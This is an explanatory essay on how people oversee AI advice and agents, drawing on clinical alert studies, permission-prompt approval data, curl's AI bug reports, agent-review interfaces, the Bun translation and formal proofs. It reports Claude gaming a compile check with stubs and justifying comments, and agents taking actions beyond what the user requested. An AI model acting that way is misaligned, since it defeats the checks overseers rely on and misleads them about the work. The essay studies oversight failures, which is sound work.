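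From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. From March onwards, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

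Visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Officers therefore spent very roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although the extra time also helped with the history and the diagnosis. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The physicians' ratings also give a rough idea of the alerts' predictive value. The table groups visits by the last colour AI Consult assigned, including visits where the officer could not see the colour, and shows how often the physicians found an error in each group.

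| Part of the visit | Errors when the last alert was red | Errors when it was yellow | Errors when it was green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

A red alert about treatment coincided with an error about two-thirds of the time. That rate is far higher than the imaginary meningitis detector's, mainly because treatment errors were so common that a third of the green visits also had one. For tests, the colours did not indicate whether there was an error. An officer who ignored every warning about tests would have missed little, which fits the results from Kano, where more than half of the model's suggestions about laboratory tests were unhelpful. The figures are approximate, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained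 an error. Officers who could see the alerts also had a chance to fix the clearest problems before the last colour appeared.

In the first month, officers with the tool finished 35% to 40% of their visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same rate as officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the system more reliable, had respected colleagues explain why red alerts mattered, and showed each officer how her rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool, while it stayed near 40% in the other group.

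If officers had been growing tired of the alerts, the share should have risen over those weeks. OpenAI's simpler explanation for the poor start is that officers often did not know how important a red alert was.

An officer who knows that her managers count red alerts might also clear one by rewording her notes. But the physicians' ratings suggest that care improved too. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, although the margins of error overlap. The coaching did not reach everyone, and the officers who left the most alerts unresolved were doing worse by the end.

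### The randomised trial

A larger test of patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after three and 14 days. A visit counted as a treatment failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or was harmed by an error such as a missed diagnosis.

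Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and between clinics, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. However, the trial does not show that patients did better or worse with AI, because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment and the confidence interval includes 1 (no effect).

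Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from advice on routine visits. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs was about as accurate in both groups.

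The physicians also examined 1,000 of the model's responses that had led to red alerts. They rated 49.4% as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

### Why officers left good advice unused

Learning to discount bad alerts would be reasonable, but the physicians did not think these alerts were bad. They judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice to be clinically unjustified. Even if those included all 195 decisions to follow it fully, the physicians judged at least 521 of the other 805 unjustified.

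"Safe and appropriate" is a lower standard than "worth doing now", though. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Advice to ask two more questions about a child's cough may be correct and still make no difference to the treatment. If half the alerts are like that, following the advice only in part may often be sensible, and a panel that reviews the record with no patients waiting may judge partial compliance too harshly.

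Njeri also describes a case that shows the risk of such a policy. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow alert, which she was free to ignore, flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Lack of time is another plausible cause. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. In the trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI. In the earlier study, officers with the tool spent over three extra minutes per visit. The two studies may have timed visits differently, but we would expect this difference if officers in the trial read the alerts and then had no time to act on them.

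The earlier study also contains some evidence against overload. Korom and colleagues found the largest benefit for treatment in visits where AI Consult had responded most often, which is where overload should have most affected clinicians who were short of time. But a clinician who takes an alert seriously revises her notes, and each revision prompts another response, so the number of responses may partly measure her effort.

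Officers sometimes ignore alerts for reasons that have little to do with the alerts themselves. Penda found that officers were reluctant to change a plan they had already explained to the patient. Patients also have expectations about medicines. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. If an officer removes an antibiotic on the model's advice, the dissatisfied patient may go to a nearby pharmacy instead.

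The trial added no incentives to follow the tool, and in the earlier study officers' response to alerts had improved only after Penda began repairs, coaching and comparisons with colleagues. Habit and motivation therefore seem at least as important as fatigue. Neither study varied the number of alerts per visit, which would test this directly. Officers also may not have seen every alert they left unresolved. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen. Penda could not establish whether the alerts had appeared on the officer's screen.

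### Permission prompts from AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask the user's permission before any step that could do damage. These requests work like alerts that appear whether or not anything is wrong, so their positive predictive value is the share of requests the user should refuse. This share is probably very small in routine programming.

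People approve nearly all the requests they get from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, put the approval rate at 93%. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that anyone has stopped reading the requests, because if 97% of the proposed commands are harmless, users should approve 97% of them.

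Better evidence comes from an experiment in the August article. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, which may account for part of the drop.

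The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support a switch to automatic checking, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before 50 prompts could have tired them.

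The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, and users see plans much less often than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line. Plans are also more likely than routine commands to need changes, so attention doesn't explain all of the difference.

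*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 12 regular users to describe how people get into the habit of approving. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This learned discounting sets in faster when the agent is better. Another user became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. A visible mistake may restore a user's attention for a while, but a reliable agent makes few such mistakes.

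*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts lead to more refusals, as they should if the number of prompts is the main problem. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was prompted about all 18. For another group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and prompted people about the other ten, which raised the share of prompts that should be refused from 39% to 70%.

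The second group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, yet approved 46.1% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Neither overload nor discounting explains this well, and a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for either to develop. Participants did seem to read the prompts. In the group that saw all 18, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They apparently approved actions that looked harmless or useful, even ones they had not asked for.

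Over time, many users turn off the prompts altogether, as some hospital wards did with their alarms. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" to make prompts go away, and only three read them carefully. In Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users may have good reason to trust the agent, but repeated approval can also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

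*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

An agent that asks only about suspicious actions can make each prompt far more informative. In March, Anthropic reported that its automatic check wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who must approve each of 10,000 actions sees ten prompts that matter. If the check referred only flagged actions to her, she would see about 48 prompts, eight of which would matter, and two dangerous actions would go ahead without her knowledge. This is better for someone who approves everything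 without reading, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command.

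## The work of checking each alternative

Judging an option takes time even when the overseer is paying full attention. An AI system can write another version of a function in seconds, but a person still needs minutes or hours to find out whether it is correct.

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. A completed sudoku takes a minute or two to check, although solving it may have taken half an hour. But a sudoku has short, complete rules for what counts as a right answer, and most work that people hand to AI doesn't. A programmer who asks for a function knows roughly what it should do. Some of the requirements are only in her head, some depend on the rest of her company's code, and some haven't occurred to anyone yet.

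### Five versions of one function

Suppose an overseer needs a function that removes duplicate customer records, and an AI assistant gives her five versions. For each one, she first has to understand how it works, including what it treats as a duplicate. Then she runs it on sample data to check that it works as described. Next she considers local constraints, such as the size of her company's database and its privacy rules. Finally, she compares it with any other versions that have passed these checks.

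The first version crashes on its first run, and she drops it within seconds. The second works well but sends customers' names to an outside service, so she rejects it when she checks it against the privacy rules. The third compares every record with every other, which is quick for her sample of 1,000 but would take about 50 trillion comparisons for the company's 10 million. The fourth treats any two records with the same email address as one customer and deletes the older record. It is short and fast and passes all her tests, but it deletes one person's record for every couple who share an email address. The fifth version is sound.

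The version that matches email addresses takes the most work to check. She can reject an option as soon as she finds an obvious fault, but she has to take a plausible one through every step, and a faulty one may still pass. To catch the fault in this version, she needs to know that some customers share an email address, which the code doesn't show. If she misses it, someone may have to restore the lost records months later. As AI systems improve, fewer of their options will crash immediately, so a growing share of the faulty ones will probably have faults that are this hard to spot.

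A simple calculation shows when the assistant saves her time. Let w be the time she needs to write the function herself, v the time to check one version, and p the chance that a version is sound. If she checks versions one at a time and stops at the first sound one, she can expect to check 1/p of them, so the assistant saves time only if

v/p < w.

If writing the function takes an hour, a check takes 15 minutes and half the versions are sound, she can expect to spend 30 minutes on checks. If only one in five is sound, she can expect to spend 75 minutes and would do better to write the function herself. Checking all five before choosing also takes 75 minutes, however good they are, so it makes sense only if the best sound version is much better than the first one she finds. The formula assumes that she never misses a fault and that the versions fail independently. Versions from the same model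 may well share a mistake, and if they do, asking for more helps less.

### Oversight burden and cognitive overload

*Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) distinguishes a software engineer's oversight burden, the total effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what the AI produces, from cognitive overload, the mental strain of evaluating, filtering and refining its suggestions. An engineer can have one without much of the other. A single draft of 3,000 lines takes her a long time to review but gives her nothing to choose between. Twenty one-line suggestions in an hour are each easy to check, but they keep interrupting her.

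Garousi's main example of overload comes from his own earlier field study. Engineers asked for a data validation layer, the part of a program that rejects malformed input, and received long outputs with alternative implementations, optional settings and extra helper functions. Much of this was useful, but the engineers had to work out which variant suited the system's architecture, naming conventions and speed requirements. They spent most of their effort "evaluating and pruning multiple plausible options" instead of writing code.

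Garousi doesn't claim to show how common or large these costs are. He collected eight sources in the summer of 2025. Seven are practitioners' accounts, such as blog and LinkedIn posts, and one is an academic paper. All seven practitioners discuss oversight, but only two of the eight sources discuss overload.

He mostly advises asking the AI for less at a time. An engineer can quickly check one test for one payment function, but a request for the complete backend of an online shop produces far more than she can easily review. He also suggests setting a fixed time for review, limiting the number of rounds with the AI before finishing by hand, and turning off continuous suggestions during difficult design work. He bases this advice on his experience with industry partners and has not measured its effect.

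### The flood of bug reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have better figures because they record the security reports they receive. Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its small security team has to decide whether each reported problem is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. Like an alert, a report contains one claim to accept or dismiss, but it usually takes much longer to check.

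From 2019, curl offered rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. According to Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, more than 15% of reports were correct in the early years. The share fell below 5% in 2025, as people began to submit reports written by language models. Hackaday's *the curl project drops bug bounties due to ai slop* (2026) describes long, intimidating reports that a model produced in seconds and that proved baseless when a knowledgeable developer examined them.

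Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve reports in one week through HackerOne, a website for reporting security problems. None was correct, and he felt he had done nothing else that week. The team did receive some good reports by other routes. A week later, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* (2025) recorded nine more, one of them correct and some of the others slow to disprove. AI also made nearly every report longer than it needed to be, and one was 736 lines long. Even understanding the claim, the first step of a check, is slow with a report of that length.

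The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Made-up reports largely disappeared that spring, but the workload grew. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) describes reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% of them correct. More of the other reports identified ordinary bugs than before, and almost every report now involved AI. In an informal online poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. This suggests that better AI models explain more of the change than curl's decision to stop paying, although people who had seen no change were probably less likely to answer.

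Better reports did not reduce the work. Suppose curl received 100 reports in some period of 2025 and five were correct. At double the volume, with 15.5% correct, the team would receive 200 reports in the same length of time. The number that fail the check would rise from 95 to 169, and the number of real vulnerabilities would rise from five to 31. Each real vulnerability takes more work than a false report, because someone has to write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish a warning to users.

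By the middle of the year, the team was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote that its key members were close to their limit. The team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. From late October, it asked people to file the less serious ones in public so that outsiders could help assess them.

Reports from experts and AI companies also need checking. In May 2026, an AI scan of curl produced five "confirmed" findings, according to a passage by Stenberg quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The curl team agreed with only one. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, describes a week-long review by a professional security engineer, presumably with OpenAI's models, that produced 22 issues. The team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

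In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed three as not bugs at all. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix if a tired maintainer had accepted it.

Forty-one of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing, so the scanner's main error was overstating how serious the problems were. AI-written reports now often include a script that triggers the problem, which makes it much quicker to confirm that a bug exists. But many of the scripts use curl in ways that hardly anyone would. To decide whether an attacker could exploit such a bug, the team needs someone who knows how people use the program.

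### Checking an agent's finished work

A curl maintainer can at least run a script to see whether a bug is real. Checking an AI agent that has spent ten minutes browsing the web is often harder, because the user sees an answer and a long record of how the agent reached it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested several ways of presenting that record. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

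Participants in the first study used the standard interface, which shows screenshots alongside the agent's plan, every action it takes and a summary of each stage. They gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

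The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks, and participants had to judge whether each answer was correct. The full record was also always available.

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A text summary linked each claim to the screenshot that supported it.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, and the assumptions it had made along the way.

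When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. On average, they spent about nine minutes on wrong answers with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the linked text. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

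Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this mistake, since it showed a sensible plan but left out much of how the agent had carried it out. For example, a plan to visit the official website and compare two prices is sensible, but the answer will still be wrong if the agent reads the wrong price.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard record and four with the new interface, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

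| Measure | Standard record | Record with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

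Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people with the standard record had rejected. Confidence rose most among participants who had accepted a wrong answer, who should ideally have been the least confident.

One likely reason is that the ticks reflected the agent's own account of its work. The researchers prepared the notes by hand but followed the agent's record even where it was mistaken, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The interface made the agent's evidence easier to find but added no independent evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect that a column of green ticks is reassuring in itself. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed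 mistakes elsewhere.

The study had only 12 participants, so a moderate improvement in accuracy remains possible. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. If so, they would probably catch fewer errors with either interface in practice than in the study.

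### When a computer does the checking

The strongest counterexample is work that a computer can check. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. The translation took Claude 11 days, while Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could have reviewed.

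Sumner could merge the result without reading it all because Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each stating what should happen in a particular case. The tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked for the Rust version as well as the original. At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and by the end the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

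The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, provided a second check. Many of Bun's crashes had come from code that used memory after releasing it. Engineers previously had to watch for this themselves, but the compiler rejects such code unless the programmer has marked it as exempt. The compiler found about 16,000 errors of various kinds in the first full draft, and 64 copies of Claude worked through them.

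Other copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One of them caught a bug in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code asked a library to close a data channel but released the channel's memory before the library had closed it. The library would then have used the released memory and released it again. This kind of review is useful but weaker than a test, because a model reviewing code may miss the same problem it missed when writing it.

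Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced some faulty functions with stubs, which are placeholders that compile without doing the real work. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

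Sumner could make that correction because he was still monitoring the work. He read the translation guide that Claude was following, and for most of the 11 days he looked through Claude's output for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions and let Claude redo the code, so one correction could fix many files.

After the merge, Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing the program continuously with automatically generated inputs. By July, Willison (2026) had found traces of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, which suggested it was already running on millions of devices. Sumner had reason to present the project favourably, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. The task also suited automatic checking unusually well, because the old program defined what the new one should do.

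A mathematical proof can show that a program works in every case within the proof's stated limits, not just the cases someone has tested. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

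The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). Reading them at one line a second, without stopping, would take a person more than five and a half years. Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step is valid. Kleppmann had argued ten months earlier, in *Prediction* (2025), that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

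Theorem's *lf-lean* makes a related argument about the time that review takes. If a person has to review each task separately, the work grows in proportion to the number of tasks. For some kinds of task, such as translating programs from one language to another, a person can define once what counts as correct and let a computer check every result against that definition. If the definition takes 40 hours to write and a manual review takes half an hour, the definition saves time after 80 tasks. Theorem has a commercial interest in this approach, and its argument applies only where one definition fits many tasks.

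### Whether the specification asks for the right thing

A proof covers only what its specification states. The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. They show that these programs finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. That rules out many serious security problems, but a calendar library that gave every month 31 days could still meet the specification.

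Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to shift from writing proofs to writing specifications. A specification is easier to review than a proof because it is much shorter, but it can still be wrong. Suppose the programmer with the duplicate customer records specifies that no two records may have the same email address. The version that deletes one member of each couple meets that specification. Claude could prove it correct and the checker would accept the proof, but the code would still delete customers from the database. She can prevent this only if she asks whether two people might share an email address, and she would have needed to ask the same question when reviewing the code by hand.

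People also don't always know in advance what they want. The aquarium in the first Magentic-UI study charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed the estimated price each wanted it calculated differently, using the average, highest or weekend price. Only two participants realised the agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Some requirements emerged only when people saw the result, so nobody could have written a complete test for the task beforehand.

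Tests and proofs can still save the overseer a lot of work when she has several options. In the duplicate-records example, a computer could reject the version that crashes and, with a large enough test database, the one that is too slow. It could also reject the one that sends names to an outside service if someone had written the privacy rule as a test. She would then have two versions to examine instead of five, but one of them would be the version that deletes customers.

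Much of the work described in earlier sections can't be checked with anything like Bun's test suite. A doctor can't check ten possible diagnoses by running a million assertions overnight, because she has to test the patient.

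## Anchoring on what the AI lists

The doctor can't test for everything, so she has to decide which diagnoses on the list are worth testing for. By then she has read the list, and *anchoring* may already have pulled her judgement towards it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued that people start from the first value they see and then adjust too little, even when that value is random.

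If an AI system is usually right, a doctor has good reason to move towards its answer, and is biased only if they move further than its accuracy justifies. To show that anchoring does harm, an experiment therefore has to include cases in which the AI's list is wrong, and check whether doctors do worse with it than without it.

### Three ways a list can mislead

Suppose the man with the itching rash has scabies, a mite infestation that isn't among the AI's ten diagnoses. His doctor might settle on the diagnosis at the top of the list because it comes first. She might never think of scabies, because she spends her time on the ten listed diseases instead of searching her own memory. Or she might think of it and dismiss it, because she assumes such a thorough list would have included it.

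The length of the list should affect each of these mistakes differently. A longer list might weaken the pull of the top entry, because the doctor can see more alternatives to it. But it also leaves less room for her own ideas, especially if she can pursue only two or three diagnoses, and it looks more complete, which can reassure her. Some of that reassurance is justified, but coverage often levels off early, as it did with AMIE, so she may have no reason to find ten entries more reassuring than six.

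The classic research on false completeness used fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure, such as a car not starting, into branches. The last branch is "all other problems". In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people took little account of what a tree left out. Deleting a branch should move its probability to "all other problems", but people move only part of it. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject came closer to the right figure but still fell short.

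Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* and found that availability, or how easily a cause comes to mind, was a broad one. The Stanford physicians who gave "none of the above" too little probability when their form named fewer diseases seem to have made the same mistake.

### The Japanese trials

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital 16 short case histories. Software had collected the histories from real patients and produced ten possible diagnoses for each. Only half of the physicians saw these lists. Everyone had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. The researchers chose eight cases where the list included the right diagnosis and eight where it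 didn't.

A companion paper, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), counted how many of the physicians' diagnoses were also on the AI's list. Physicians without the list matched it by coincidence more than half the time, so the relevant measure is the difference between the groups.

| Measure | Physicians with the AI list | Physicians without it |
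|---|---|---|
| Found the right diagnosis, all cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Found it when the list included it | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Found it when the list left it out | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| Diagnoses that matched the list, all cases | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Diagnoses that matched the list when it left out the right one | 56.1% | 39.9% |

The physicians clearly took diagnoses from the list, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The list seems to have helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, although neither difference was statistically significant.

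Physicians with the list wrote 490 diagnoses and those without it wrote 485, so the AI's suggestions mostly replaced the physicians' own ideas. In cases where the list was wrong, Harada and colleagues counted 107 diagnoses from outside the list among physicians who had it and 149 among those who didn't. About a quarter of these were right in each group (27 of 107 and 34 of 149), which suggests that the list did harm by reducing how many of their own ideas physicians wrote down, without making those ideas worse.

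The list influenced physicians' first-ranked diagnoses less than their others. It raised the share of diagnoses that matched it by 10 percentage points for those ranked first and by 19 points for those ranked third. Most residents and senior physicians said they had made their own diagnoses before checking the list, so they may have used it mainly to fill the remaining spaces.

Most interns said they had looked at the AI's list right after reading the history. Their diagnoses matched the list 79.3% of the time, compared with 52.5% for interns who didn't have it. In a quarter of their cases, every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from the list, compared with 9.4% for senior physicians. The trial had only five interns, and they differed from the other physicians in both experience and when they read the list, so either could explain the difference.

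Whether a list like this helps depends on its coverage, c. If it raises accuracy by 11.4 points when it includes the answer and lowers it by 7.9 points when it doesn't, the average change is

11.4c − 7.9(1 − c).

The list has no net effect on accuracy when its coverage, the share of cases in which it includes the right diagnosis, is about 41%. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) found the right diagnosis on 45% of the same software's lists for 381 patients who were later admitted to hospital. At that rate, the list would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 80% coverage, the gain would be 7.5 points if doctors treated the better list in the same way. But they would probably trust it more, and so lose more accuracy when it was wrong. The trial was small, so these figures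 are rough.

A doctor could avoid much of the loss if she could tell when the right diagnosis was missing from the list. Sakamoto and colleagues tested this with 20 physicians and 20 cases. Each case came with a list of ten diagnoses, and half the lists included the right one. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether the right diagnosis was on the list. They were correct 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They said yes in 87 of the 100 judgments where the list contained the right diagnosis, and in 64 of the 100 where it didn't.

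Having to answer the question didn't make the physicians more careful. The ten who had to answer it found the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the ten who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that a list of ten looks complete, but no one in the study saw a shorter list, so it can't show that ten entries reassure a doctor more than three.

### Rare blood diseases

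Language models probably cover more rare diseases than the Japanese software did, and few doctors have seen many of these diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, China, to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. Each physician answered after reading the admission record, again after seeing ten diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

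The 14 physicians who were not blood specialists improved significantly after seeing the list, and their scores were no longer statistically different from the specialists'. The specialists had started high and didn't improve significantly. The model's reasoning added little for anyone, so the benefit came mainly from the names on the list.

The gain largely disappeared when the list lacked the right diagnosis. Yu and colleagues report that the odds of a physician failing to improve were about 46 times higher in those cases, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. Much of that difference follows from how they defined improvement, so it is weaker evidence of anchoring than it appears. They counted a physician as improved if the right diagnosis appeared in a later answer, and a list without that diagnosis couldn't supply it.

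A count of physicians who had the right diagnosis and then dropped it would be better evidence of harm. Yu and colleagues say that performance sometimes declined, but their analysis groups the physicians who did worse with those whose answers stayed the same. The physicians rated the faulty lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so they may not have noticed anything wrong while deciding.

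### Five diagnoses or one with reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared a list of diagnoses with other ways of presenting the same kind of advice. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, five diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

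| Form of help | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they followed a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% first, 80% anywhere on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis.

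The list of five diagnoses included the right one as often as the step-by-step version gave it, but the radiologists gained far less from the list. Both versions were about 200 words long, so the amount of reading can't explain the difference.

Radiologists followed a wrong first answer more than twice as often when four alternatives came with it. These results are evidence that alternatives don't weaken the influence of the top entry. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that named options narrow what a doctor considers, and that a list of five creates a stronger illusion of completeness than a shorter one. The top entry may also seem more credible because it was apparently ranked above four others.

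Part of the difference may come from GPT-4's answers rather than from how radiologists read them. Each format needed its own prompt, and the prompts changed the model's answers. Its first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, but in only four with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists might have made some of the same extra errors unaided, which would look like following the AI.

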